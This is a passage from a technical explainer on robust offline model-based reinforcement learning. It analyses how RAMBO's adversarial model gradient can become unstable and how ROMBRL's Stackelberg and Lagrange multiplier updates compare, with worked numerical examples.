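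against the comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$. The second term is the cost of too much pessimism and the third that of too little. At $w = 2\sqrt{\xi}/a$ the bound equals $2a\sqrt{\xi}$, exactly what the constrained problem gives by the same argument. A weight ten times too large or too small makes it about three times as large. But the best weight depends on the coverage coefficient, which the user can't calculate, whereas the constrained planner doesn't need to know it.

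These arguments support a fixed penalty, in units of reward, for every departure from a reference model. RAMBO's penalty isn't fixed, because RAMBO divides the advantages by their standard deviation $\sigma$. This makes the effective penalty weight $\sigma/w$, which changes as the critic's values change, so training doesn't minimise one fixed penalised objective. RAMBO also penalises departures only at recorded pairs, so its adversary can make action C look worse than the reference model predicts without the penalty that Hansen and Sargent's agent would incur. However, penalising that departure also has a drawback, since the reference model may be far too optimistic about C.

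## How is the model pushed toward low values, and why can that become unstable?

RAMBO's loss adds the policy's value, multiplied by $w$, to the ordinary likelihood loss. The likelihood part is easy to differentiate because the network outputs a formula for the probability of each recorded transition. The value part is harder because it depends on next states and rewards that the model generates at random, and a random draw has no derivative. Rigter and colleagues compute this part's gradient with the standard reinforcement learning method for policies, which also act at random.

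### From the policy gradient to the model gradient

For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the policy gradient theorem says

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\; a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $d$ counts how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. To use it, one samples some actions and makes each of them more probable in proportion to its value.

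The model gradient has the same form. For a model with parameters $\phi$,

$$\nabla_\phi V_\phi^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\; a\sim\pi,\; (s',r)\sim \hat T_\phi}\big[\,(r+\gamma V_\phi^\pi(s'))\,\nabla_\phi \log \hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

The proof takes four steps:

1. Write the value of a state as an average over actions and outcomes, $V_\phi^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s',r}\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\,(r+\gamma V_\phi^\pi(s'))$.
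2. Differentiate it with the product rule. One part comes from the changed probabilities of this step's outcomes, and the other is $\gamma$ times the average gradient of the value at the next state.
3. Expand the gradient at the next state in the same way, and repeat. The result is a sum of the first part over all the states that the policy visits, weighted by $d$.
4. Replace $\nabla_\phi \hat T_\phi$ with $\hat T_\phi \nabla_\phi \log \hat T_\phi$, which is the same quantity. The sum over outcomes is now an average over the model's own draws, so sampling can estimate it.

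The model acts like a second policy whose "state" is the pair $(s,a)$ and whose "action" is the next state and reward. Training updates the agent's policy by gradient ascent on the value and the model by gradient descent on the same value. Soft actor-critic updates the policy using the critic's derivative with respect to the action, but the model's update uses the critic's values without differentiating the critic.

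### The baseline

Samples of this gradient can be extremely noisy. For example, action A has a modelled success rate of 0.6, and the model's parameter is the log-odds of success. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.4 for a success and −0.6 for a failure. If the agent also collects a reward of 99 later whatever happens, a success is worth 100 and a failure 99. A sampled success contributes $100 \times 0.4 = 40$ and a sampled failure $99 \times (-0.6) = -59.4$. These average to the correct gradient, 0.24, but their standard deviation is about 49.

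Rigter and colleagues remove most of this noise by subtracting $Q_\phi^\pi(s,a)$, here 99.6, from each sampled value. This difference is the advantage from the previous section. A success now contributes $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and a failure $(-0.6)\times(-0.6) = 0.36$. The average is still 0.24, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.1. Without the subtraction, reaching the same precision would take roughly 250,000 times as many samples.

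The subtraction leaves the average unchanged because the model's probabilities always add up to 1. Raising some of them lowers others, so any number that is the same for every outcome of a state-action pair cancels out. For the same reason, an error in the critic's estimate of $Q_\phi^\pi(s,a)$ only adds noise. An error in its estimate of $V_\phi^\pi(s')$ differs between outcomes, so it changes the direction in which the model moves.

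### The origin in robust adversarial training

The idea of training against a learned opponent came from work on simulated robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to push the robot off balance. This adversary applied a force to the foot on Hopper, and to the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah. Its reward was the negative of the robot's. Training alternated between several updates to the robot's policy and several to the adversary's, holding the other fixed each time. Across 50 training runs per task, robots trained this way earned more reward on average than robots trained without an adversary, even when nothing pushed them during the test. The scheme remains in use, including in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025).

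Pinto and colleagues capped the adversary's force and warned that very large forces make learning unstable, since a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) makes a similar point about adversaries that aren't penalized for larger disturbances. It replaces the adversary's objective with the ratio of the robot's cost to the squared size of the disturbance, so a larger disturbance raises the objective only if the cost grows by a larger factor than the squared size does. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) reports a separate problem, that new adversaries could exploit a policy trained against only one.

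RAMBO uses the model itself as the adversary, which gives the adversary far more power. A separate adversary that applies a force to the foot still has to act through the simulator's physics, and the simulator still computes the reward. RAMBO's adversary sets the next state and the reward directly. Its changes have no cap at each step and are limited only by the likelihood loss, which applies at recorded state-action pairs.

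### A Gaussian prediction with and without data

RAMBO's networks predict a Gaussian distribution, and one dimension is enough to show how the two terms interact. Let the fitted model predict a next state with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $g$ be the slope of the critic, meaning the rate at which $r+\gamma V(s')$ rises with the next state. Hold $\sigma$ fixed, ignore the normalisation of advantages for now, and suppose the policy visits this pair in simulation as often as it occurs in the data. The adversary then chooses a mean $\mu$ to minimise

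$$w\,g\,\mu + \frac{(\mu-\hat\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu = \hat\mu - w\,g\,\sigma^2.$$

The adversarial term shifts the model's predicted mean toward states the critic values less, until the data-fitting loss balances it. With a critic slope of $g=100$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$, the mean shifts by 0.0003 at RAMBO's usual adversarial weight of 0.0003, and by 0.1, a full standard deviation, at a weight of 0.1. The shift is smaller when the model is more certain, because the data-fitting loss rises faster around a narrower Gaussian.

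At a pair with no data, the second term is missing, so the derivative is $wg$ wherever the mean is. Every update therefore moves the mean further down the slope. It stops only if the critic's curve flattens, the policy stops visiting the pair, training ends, or weights shared with recorded pairs keep it from moving further.

The calculation also held $\sigma$ fixed, but the networks predict the variance as well, and this can undo the balance even where there are data. Let $\hat\sigma$ be the fitted standard deviation and $\sigma$ the one the adversary chooses. Averaged over recorded outcomes, and with the best mean for each $\sigma$, the loss is

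$$\ln\sigma + \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{w^2g^2\sigma^2}{2} + \text{constant}.$$

This expression falls without limit as $\sigma$ grows, because widening the prediction lowers the log-likelihood only logarithmically and reduces the penalty for large shifts of the mean. It has a local minimum near the fitted model only if $w g\hat\sigma$ is below 1/2, in which case training that starts there can stay there. At $\hat\sigma=0.1$, the minimum disappears for slopes $g$ above 50 when $w=0.1$, and above about 16,700 when $w=0.0003$.

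Normalising the advantages prevents this runaway if all pairs in a batch are alike, because the slope then cancels out. In a mixed batch, a pair can still lose its resting point if its advantages vary more than $1/(2w)$ times as much as those of the whole batch. That factor is 5 at $w=0.1$ and about 1,700 at $w=0.0003$. No advantage in a batch of 256 can be more than about 16 standard deviations from the mean, so a factor of 1,700 cannot be reached unless the policy visits the pair far more often than it appears in the data. A cap on the predicted variance would also stop the runaway. Implementations of such networks often have one, but Rigter and colleagues do not mention it.

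### Noise from a nearly certain model

The size of $\sigma$ also affects how noisy the updates are. A sampled next state can be written as $s'=\mu+\sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal draw. The derivative of its log-probability with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{s'-\mu}{\sigma^2}=\frac{z}{\sigma},$$

and the sampled gradient is this number times the advantage. For an advantage of a given size, the sampled gradient therefore grows as $1/\sigma$. A nearly deterministic model with $\sigma=0.01$ multiplies it by about 100.

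With a perfect critic and a straight slope, this would do little harm. The advantage would be $g\sigma z$, the two factors of $\sigma$ would cancel, and the sampled gradient would be $gz^2$, which averages to $g$. But errors in the critic don't shrink with $\sigma$. Suppose $g=10$ and the critic's estimate of $Q(s,a)$ is off by 5 at every pair, a small error when values are in the hundreds. At $\sigma=0.01$ this adds noise with a standard deviation of 500 to each sample. Averaging over RAMBO's batch of 256 reduces that to about 31, still three times the true gradient of 10, whereas at $\sigma=1$ the averaged noise would be about 0.3.

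The D4RL robots obey deterministic physics, so a well-fitted model can have a very small $\sigma$. This makes the adversarial gradient larger by a factor of about $1/\sigma$, but the likelihood gradient grows by the same factor, because recorded outcomes also differ from the predicted mean by about $\sigma$. The adversarial noise is therefore tiny next to the noise from the recorded transitions when the adversarial weight is 0.0003, but at a weight of 0.1, a simulated transition with a normalised advantage of 16 can move the model more than a typical recorded one does.

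### The loop between critic and model

RAMBO uses one critic to train both the policy and the model, and the model in turn generates half of the critic's training data. An error can therefore feed on itself:

1. The critic underestimates some state that the data do not cover.
2. The model gradient makes transitions to that state more probable, because their advantages are negative.
3. The critic trains on these simulated transitions and lowers its estimates for the states that lead there.
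4. The lower estimates give the model more low-value states to aim for.

Recorded transitions make up the other half of each batch, but they directly correct the critic only at recorded state-action pairs. Elsewhere, the critic's targets are the model's predicted reward plus the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, and both may be wrong in the same direction.

Small shifts can also add up to large losses. Suppose the reward equals the state, the state would normally stay constant, and the adversary lowers every predicted next state by 0.01. After $t$ steps the state is $0.01t$ too low. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value falls by $0.01\times\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2 = 99$. RAMBO's simulated runs are only 2 or 5 steps long, but short runs don't prevent this buildup because the critic's estimates link them.

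The design partly limits this loop. The model gradient uses transitions from the current policy, so when the policy moves away from actions whose values have fallen, the adversary stops lowering the values of those state-action pairs. Pessimism is supposed to work this way, and in the one-dimensional example it left the policy at the best recorded action. The effect is weaker if the alternatives look just as bad, or if shared weights spread the pessimism to recorded actions.

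The theory rules out unlimited losses by assumption. Uehara and Sun assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the worst model can lower the value of an untried action no further than 0. Their adversary must also choose from a fixed class of models and stay within the radius. Rigter and colleagues likewise describe the adversary as choosing rewards between a minimum and a maximum, which would keep the value at or above $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. But a Gaussian reward prediction is unbounded, and their paper does not mention clipping. Clipping the predicted rewards to their known range would restore the lower bound on the model's true value. On AntMaze, where Rigter and colleagues subtract 1 so that every reward is −1 or 0, that bound is −100. The critic's estimates could still fall below it, because the critic is a network with unbounded outputs.

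A critic trained on simulated data can become unstable even without an adversarial model. To choose settings without testing them in the environment, Rigter and colleagues computed the average Q-value at the end of training plus its variance over the last 100 iterations. With $w=0$, where the model receives no adversarial updates, this sum was 259 on Walker2d medium-replay but 6.9 billion on Walker2d medium-expert. The sum alone doesn't show whether the Q-values shot up or down.

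### What Adam and the number of updates do to the weight

In the Gaussian calculation, $w$ determines where the mean settles on covered data. Away from the data, the mean may never settle, and the outcome then depends on how far the model moves before training stops. RAMBO makes 1,000 model updates in each of 2,000 iterations, or 2 million in all, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003.

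Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the weight $w$ cancels for a parameter that affects only pairs without data. Each update then moves that parameter by about the learning rate, as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. If the parameter also affects recorded pairs, noise from the likelihood term contributes to the estimated size, and $w$ matters again.

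The table shows how far a parameter would move in 2 million updates if the value gradient had a constant size of 1 before weighting and fitting the data did not consistently push the parameter in any one direction.

| Optimiser and parameter | $w=0.0003$ | $w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.18 | 60 |
| Adam, no likelihood gradient | 600 | 600 |
| Adam, likelihood noise of size 1 | 0.18 | 60 |

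Without likelihood noise, Adam makes a weight of 0.0003 as strong as one of 0.1, so only a weight of exactly 0 stops the drift. In a real network, most parameters affect both recorded and unrecorded pairs, so the last row is probably closer to the truth, although the data would also pull such parameters back. The experiments of Qiao and colleagues also suggest this, since weights from 0 to 0.005 gave similar Q-values, while weights of 0.05 and 0.1 made them diverge. If parameters without data caused most of the divergence, a weight of 0.0003 should already have behaved much like 0.1.

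The number of updates can matter as much as the weight, because the distance in the last row is proportional to their product. The one-dimensional example used a weight of 0.03 for 15 iterations. If each iteration also had 1,000 model updates, the product is 450. On the robots, a weight of 0.0003 over 2 million updates gives 600. By this measure, the total adversarial pressure was about the same, even though the weights differ by a factor of 100. Copying a published weight while changing the learning rate, the batch size or the length of training therefore results in a different setting.

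### Does the model seek out sharp drops in value?

Qiao and colleagues attribute the instability to the model gradient itself. They say it pushes the model to explore regions where the value drops sharply, which may lead to underestimated Q-values and exploding gradients. They measured Q-values, scores and the size of the adversarial gradient at five weights on nine D4RL datasets. They did not report which regions the model's predictions reached or how steep the critic was there, so their explanation is an inference from those measurements.

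The Gaussian calculation supports part of it. The shift $wg\sigma^2$ is proportional to the slope, so, other things equal, predictions move furthest where the critic is steepest and, in several dimensions, in the directions where the value falls fastest. But the model gradient uses only sampled next states, nearly all of which lie within three standard deviations of the mean. A model with $\sigma=0.01$ will almost never sample a sharp drop that begins 0.1 away, so the drop has no effect until the predictions have drifted close to it.

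The critic's steepness alone also does not easily explain exploding gradients. If the code normalises advantages as the original RAMBO does, even a huge drop in value enters the gradient as a number no larger than about 16. Any further increase has to come from the other factor, $\nabla_\phi\log\hat T_\phi$. This factor is large when $\sigma$ is very small, and it can also grow when simulated states lie far outside the recorded range and give the network very large inputs. A steep critic may start the drift towards such states, but it would not directly cause the gradients to explode.

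Another possible explanation is the loss of a resting point. With advantages of at most 16 standard deviations, the condition derived above first fails at a weight of about 0.03, between the 0.005 and 0.05 that Qiao and colleagues tested. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation leaves out shared weights and differences in how often the policy and the data visit each pair. Logging the predicted variances, the critic's slope at the sampled states and the distance of those states from the data would help distinguish these explanations.

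## Why are the policy, the model and the multiplier hard to train together?

The calculations so far mostly kept the policy fixed while the model changed. In training both change, so the gradient for each is computed against a version of the other that is about to be updated. Some algorithms also learn the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the weight on the distance constraint, so three things change together.

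A game with one number per player shows the basic difficulty. The policy player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ large, and the model player chooses $y$ to make it small. At $x=y=0$, neither player can gain by moving alone, so a training method should end there. The real problem also contains such products. With the actions A, B and C from earlier, the value is the sum, over actions, of the policy's probability of the action times the model's success rate for it.

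### Spirals and circles

Suppose both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1\,x.$$

The pair spirals outward even though each player follows its gradient correctly. The new squared distance from the origin is $(x+0.1y)^2 + (y-0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$, so the squared distance grows by 1% at every step. After 1,000 steps, the distance is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$ times as large.

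If the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, the pair stops spiralling outward. The quantity $x^2+y^2+0.1xy$ then stays constant, and the pair follows a nearly circular path, going round about once every 63 steps without getting closer to the origin. If each player takes $n$ steps before the other moves, the effective step size is $0.1n$, and the pair diverges again once $n$ exceeds 20. RAMBO takes turns of 1,000 updates, although its steps are much smaller.

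Curvature pulls the pair inward. Adding a term $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}y^2$ to the game penalizes the model player for moving $y$ away from 0. With steps of 0.1, turn-taking then converges for any small positive $\kappa$, and simultaneous steps converge if $\kappa$ is above 0.1. In RAMBO, the likelihood loss supplies this curvature at recorded state-action pairs. Where there are no data, $\kappa$ can be close to 0, which makes the game much more like plain $xy$.

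Curvature also explains why the two players need different learning rates. For a given $x$, the model player's best reply is $y=-x/\kappa$. If $y$ moves much faster than $x$, it stays near that reply, and $x$ moves steadily toward 0. For small steps, the circling disappears once the model's learning rate is at least $4/\kappa^2$ times the policy's. This ratio is 4 at $\kappa=1$ and 400 at $\kappa=0.1$, so the weaker the pull of the data, the more slowly the policy has to learn relative to the model.

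### What convergence theory covers

With neural networks, the value is neither concave in the policy's weights nor convex in the model's, so the order in which the two are optimized matters. Suppose there are two actions and two models, and a different action succeeds in each model. A deterministic policy always fails if the model is chosen in response to it, but always succeeds if the policy is chosen second. In worst-case planning the model is chosen second, and updating the model faster than the policy approximates this. If the policy is updated faster instead, training can end with a policy that does well against one particular model and badly against the others.

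Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader, the one who replies the follower, and the game a Stackelberg game. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff that training in such games converges to a local equilibrium with probability 1 if it starts close enough to it. The leader's update must include a correction, described below, for the follower's response, and the leader's learning rate must be of the same order as the follower's or smaller. The gradient estimates must be unbiased, and the learning rates must shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

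This is a fairly weak guarantee for a training run that starts from an arbitrary network. The theorem doesn't establish how large the neighbourhood is or how good the equilibrium is. The published pseudocode for ROMBRL uses constant learning rates, whose squares add up to infinity, and a learned critic biases its gradient estimates. The theorem shows that the updates move towards the right kind of point, which is more than anyone has shown for RAMBO's alternating updates, but it doesn't guarantee that a given run will reach one.

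### How a multiplier overshoots

RAMBO avoids one source of instability by fixing the weight. The usual way to learn a multiplier is dual ascent, which changes it in proportion to the current violation of the constraint:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(D - \xi)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the model's current distance from the fitted model, averaged over the data, $\xi$ is the radius, and $\eta_\lambda$ is the multiplier's learning rate. While $\lambda$ stays positive, it is a running total of past violations, so it is still high after a violation ends and still low after a new one begins.

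For example, suppose the policy is fixed at $x=1$ and the distance is $D=y^2/2$, the KL divergence between two Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by $y$. With a radius of 0.5, the worst allowed model is $y=-1$ and the correct multiplier is $\lambda=1$. Both start at 0 and have a learning rate of 0.1. The model reaches the boundary after ten steps, but $\lambda$ is still 0, so the model keeps moving. By step 21 it is at $y=-1.78$, where its distance is more than three times the radius. The growing multiplier brings the model back inside the set at step 35, but by then $\lambda$ is 1.41, which pushes the model to $y=-0.79$, well short of the boundary, before both settle. A policy trained during these steps would face an adversary that is too harsh at first and too mild later.

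Near the solution of this example, the oscillation disappears if the multiplier's learning rate is less than a quarter of the model's. But if a slow multiplier starts too low, the model strays even further before the multiplier rises.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for oscillations in safety-constrained reinforcement learning. The multiplier lags behind changes in the policy's behaviour, so the policy swings between being too cautious and exceeding its limit on unsafe events such as collisions.

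### Corrections from control engineering and optimisation

Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020 to treat the multiplier as a controller, like the one that holds a room at a set temperature. Dual ascent corresponds to the integral part of such a controller, because it adds up past errors. They added two more parts:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \underbrace{K_I \sum (D-\xi)}_{\text{integral}} + \underbrace{K_P\,(D-\xi)}_{\text{proportional}} + \underbrace{K_D\,\Delta D}_{\text{derivative}}\Big).$$

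The proportional part responds to the current violation, so it vanishes as soon as the violation does. The derivative part responds to the change $\Delta D$ since the last update, and can raise the multiplier while the model is still inside the set but approaching the boundary quickly. In the example above, a proportional coefficient of 1 is enough to remove the oscillation near the solution without slowing the multiplier. However, Zhang and colleagues object that the method adds settings to tune and lacks theoretical guarantees, and they cite evidence that it often does no better than plain dual ascent.

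An older technique, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a quadratic penalty on the violation:

$$V + \lambda\,(D-\xi) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(D-\xi)^2.$$

The gradient of the two penalty terms is $(\lambda + \rho(D-\xi))$ times the gradient of $D$, so near a binding constraint the quadratic term acts like a proportional correction with coefficient $\rho$. For an inequality constraint, the method replaces $\lambda + \rho(D-\xi)$ with 0 whenever it would be negative.

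The quadratic term also adds curvature, which can fix a failure of the ordinary Lagrangian. In the earlier example of the slipping robot, no multiplier made the adversary choose the worst model within the radius, which had a slip rate of 0.5. With $\lambda=0.75$ and $\rho=4$, the augmented loss falls until the slip rate reaches 0.5 and then rises, so gradient descent stops at 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to a harder version of the safety problem, in which every state has its own constraint and a neural network outputs a multiplier for each state. Plain dual ascent is even less stable here. An update that raises the multiplier in a dangerous state can also raise it in safe states nearby, and when the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network's output there may drift from the value it had learned. Zhang and colleagues instead compute a target for each state, the old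 multiplier plus $\rho$ times the current violation (or 0 if the sum is negative), and fit the network to these targets by regression. They report that their method beat existing safe-learning algorithms on both reward and safety and that training was steadier. A rectangular uncertainty set would pose a similar problem, because it puts a separate constraint on every state-action pair.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid gradient steps on the multiplier. They describe Lagrangian methods for offline safety problems as prone to oscillation, divergence or policies with almost no reward. Their algorithm, O3SRL, keeps a short list of fixed multipliers and uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which learns from repeated trials which option to pick. In each round it does three things:

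1. Pick a multiplier from the list.
2. Subtract that price times the excess cost from every recorded reward, and make a few policy updates on the altered data with any offline learning algorithm.
3. Update the bandit's preferences according to the result.

A list of two multipliers was enough for state-of-the-art results on their safety benchmark, and going beyond five brought little further gain. Their convergence theorem applies to an idealised version of the algorithm and covers the average of all the policies and multipliers produced during training, not the final ones. This distinction matters in the turn-taking game above, where the pair never reaches the origin but its average position over a full lap is very close to it. Averaging policies is easy in theory, since one can pick a past policy at random before each run, but it requires storing many networks.

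*Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applies the augmented Lagrangian to offline learning, in a method that estimates how often a policy visits each state. The constraints require the estimated frequencies to match the ones the policy really produces. The paper proves that with the quadratic term, the loss against the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, provided the data cover that policy. This theorem is about the amount of data, and the paper mentions steadier optimisation only as a likely further benefit.

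None of these methods has an adversarial model, and most of the evidence comes from safety constraints on the policy, so the results may not carry over to the adversarial case. The adversarial constraint is easier to measure, because the distance between the adversarial model and the fitted one can be computed directly at the recorded pairs, whereas checking a safety constraint from fixed data requires estimating how the policy would behave in the real environment, which Chemingui and colleagues call highly unstable. But the adversarial case has a model to train as well as a policy and a multiplier, and the correct multiplier changes every time the policy does.

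### ROMBRL's three update rules

Chen and colleagues bring a learned multiplier and the Stackelberg view together in ROMBRL. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the model's. $V(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's value in the model, and $D(\phi)$ is the KL divergence from the fitted model to the current one, averaged over the data. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\phi,\lambda) = V(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\,\big(D(\phi)-\xi\big).$$

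In every version, the model moves down the gradient of $L$. The versions differ in how they update the policy and the multiplier.

**Alternating.** The policy moves up $\nabla_\theta V$ and treats the model as fixed, while $\lambda$ stays constant. RAMBO's updates follow this pattern.

**Stackelberg with a fixed multiplier.** The policy update takes into account that the model will respond. At the model's best reply, $\nabla_\phi L = 0$. If the policy changes slightly, the reply must shift so that this gradient stays at 0, which gives

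$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\phi} L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L.$$

By the chain rule, the policy then moves in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta V - \big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\phi}L\big)^{-1}\nabla_\phi V.$$

This update doesn't exist in the plain game $xy$ because the second derivative in $y$ is 0, which has no inverse. The model player also has no best reply, because it can always gain by moving further.

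**Stackelberg with a learned multiplier.** ROMBRL itself updates $\lambda$ by dual ascent and takes into account that both the model and the price will respond. A matrix $H$ replaces the inverse in the formula above:

$$H = A^{-1} + \lambda\,\frac{A^{-1}b\,b^{\top}A^{-1}}{S}, \qquad S = (D-\xi) - \lambda\, b^{\top}A^{-1}b,$$

with $A = \nabla^2_\phi L$ and $b = \nabla_\phi D$.

This last rule requires the model to learn much faster than the multiplier, and the multiplier much faster than the policy. The model then stays close to its best response at the current multiplier, and the multiplier stays close to its correct value for the current policy. Chen and colleagues take this ordering from theory on Stackelberg games and constrained optimisation, but do not separately prove that the combination converges.

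In the working version, each iteration simulates short runs and makes several passes over them to update the policy, the model and the multiplier. Because the model keeps changing, these runs soon go out of date. ROMBRL therefore masks the gradient of transitions whose probability has changed too much, a technique from the policy-learning algorithm PPO.

### Approximating the second derivatives

A model with 100,000 weights has a matrix of 10 billion second derivatives, which would fill 40 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry. ROMBRL would have to invert this matrix at every policy update. Two approximations make the computation feasible.

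Chen and colleagues first replace the second derivative of each log-probability with minus the product of its first derivatives, $-\nabla\log\hat T\,\nabla\log\hat T^{\top}$. The two agree on average if the outcomes are drawn from the model being differentiated. The outcomes in the distance term are drawn from the fitted model, so there the two agree on average only while the adversarial model equals the fitted one.

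For the value term, they argue that the error involves only immediate rewards and is negligible when rewards are rare. Rewards are not rare for the D4RL robots, which receive one at every step. The argument also seems to contain a mistake. They move the expected later reward outside an integral over next states, although that reward depends on the next state. Suppose an action succeeds with a modelled probability of 0.8, and success leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 one step later. Without discounting, and with the log-odds as the model's parameter, the second derivative of the value is $0.8\times0.2\times(1-1.6)=-0.096$. The approximation gives 0. Yet the action's immediate reward is always 0, so the argument implies there should be no error. In general, the approximation drops the curvature that arises within a single transition and keeps only the part that arises between different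 steps.

The other approximation makes $A$ easier to invert. ROMBRL estimates $A$ from a limited number of sampled trajectories and transitions, so the estimate is a sum of a few column-times-row products plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula, makes it possible to invert such a matrix by inverting only small matrices whose size is the number of samples. Computation time then grows in proportion to the number of weights. On one Nvidia V100, ROMBRL took 31.9 milliseconds per epoch, compared with 28.1 for RAMBO, and used about the same memory. The drawback is that, in any direction the samples miss, the estimated curvature is just the small constant that multiplies the identity.

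### What the ablation and the appendix report

Chen and colleagues compared the three rules on Walker2d medium. Alternating updates gave the lowest return, the Stackelberg rule with a fixed multiplier did only marginally better, and the rule with a learned multiplier did far better than both. The main text reports this comparison only for Walker2d medium, which is not typical because it has the second-largest gap between ROMBRL and RAMBO among the twelve robot datasets in their noisy benchmark.

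Their appendix tests the learning rates on Hopper medium-replay with 5% noise in the state changes. The score was high with a rate of 0.01 for the model and 0.0001 for the policy, but collapsed when the policy's rate was at least as high as the model's. With both at 0.01, for example, it fell to about 3.3. This agrees with the theory, but the policy's rate there is also 100 times its value in the successful setting, and a policy that learns this fast might fail against a fixed model too. The tests don't vary the multiplier's rate, so only the theory supports placing it between the other two.

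On the same dataset, they tried radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 under three levels of noise. A small radius was enough at 5% noise. At 20%, a radius of 1 did worse, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance. The noise is present only in the test environment, so this experiment tests protection against a changed environment and is little help in choosing a radius to account for estimation error.

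All their other experiments use a radius of 10, which is 400,000 times the largest radius at which their bound is informative for $\gamma=0.99$. For a Gaussian of fixed width, a divergence of 10 lets the adversary move one output by 4.5 standard deviations, or all twelve of Hopper's outputs (eleven state variables and the reward) by 1.3 each. The constraint still limits the model in practice, but the guarantee doesn't explain why a radius of this size works.

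### Does the policy need to anticipate the model?

Chen and colleagues criticise RAMBO for ignoring that the worst model depends on the policy. This sounds like a serious omission, but a classical result, Danskin's theorem, says that the exact worst-case gradient doesn't need that information. Let

$$F(\theta) = \min_{\phi\in\mathcal{M}_D} V(\theta,\phi),$$

where the uncertainty set $\mathcal{M}_D$ is closed and bounded and doesn't depend on $\theta$. If the worst model $\phi^*$ is unique, then, for a smooth $V$,

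$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta V(\theta,\phi^*).$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient, computed in the worst model as if that model were fixed. A small change in the policy moves the worst model, but $\phi^*$ already minimises the value within the set, so a small shift along the set's boundary has no first-order effect on the value. If several models tie for worst, $F$ can have a kink and the gradient may not exist, but ROMBRL's correction doesn't address that case.

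The uncertainty set in ROMBRL depends only on the data, the fitted model and the radius, so the theorem applies. Its correction should therefore vanish when the model and the multiplier have solved the inner problem exactly. The published formulas confirm this in four steps:

1. If the constraint binds, $D=\xi$, so $S = -\lambda\,b^{\top}A^{-1}b$.
2. Inserting this into $H$ cancels $\lambda$ and leaves
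$$H = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}b\,b^{\top}A^{-1}}{b^{\top}A^{-1}b}.$$
3. At the inner solution $\nabla_\phi L = 0$, which means $\nabla_\phi V = -\lambda b$.
4. Therefore $H\,\nabla_\phi V = -\lambda\,(A^{-1}b - A^{-1}b) = 0$.

The derivation assumes, as Chen and colleagues do, that the matrices are invertible. If the constraint doesn't bind, $\lambda$, $\nabla_\phi V$ and the correction are all zero.

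By contrast, the correction in the Stackelberg rule with a fixed multiplier contains $A^{-1}\nabla_\phi V = -\lambda A^{-1}b$. This term is generally not 0 at the inner solution, because the model minimises the value plus a penalty while the policy maximises the value alone. If the policy maximised the same penalised objective, Danskin's theorem would apply again and the correction would disappear. The fixed-multiplier rule therefore improves a quantity that differs from both the constrained worst case and the penalised one.

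ROMBRL's correction can then help only where training has left the inner problem unsolved. The one-number example shows how it could help there. Again let the value be $xy$ with $x=1$, the distance $y^2/2$ and the radius 0.5, and suppose the multiplier already has its correct value of 1. The worst model is $y=-1$, so the exact worst-case gradient for the policy is −1. The table gives the gradient each rule would use if the model were at a different point.

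| Model's position $y$ | Alternating | Stackelberg, fixed multiplier | Stackelberg, learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fitted model) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| −1 (worst model) | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.12 |

ROMBRL's rule stays close to the exact gradient even when the model has moved only halfway to the worst model or has overshot it. Alternating updates are correct only when the model has reached the worst model, and at that point the fixed-multiplier rule is twice as pessimistic as it should be. This is a good reason to use ROMBRL's correction when the model lags behind.

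The correction does depend on the multiplier $\lambda$, however. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 instead of 1, the last column at $y=-0.5$ would be −6.5. The formula can also break down outside the uncertainty set, where $S$ may pass through 0 and make the correction infinite. That cannot happen in this example, but it can if the value curves upward more strongly in the model's parameters than the penalty does.

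The correction matters less the closer the model is to its best reply, and the required ordering of the learning rates already keeps the model close. More model updates per policy update might achieve the same result without second derivatives.

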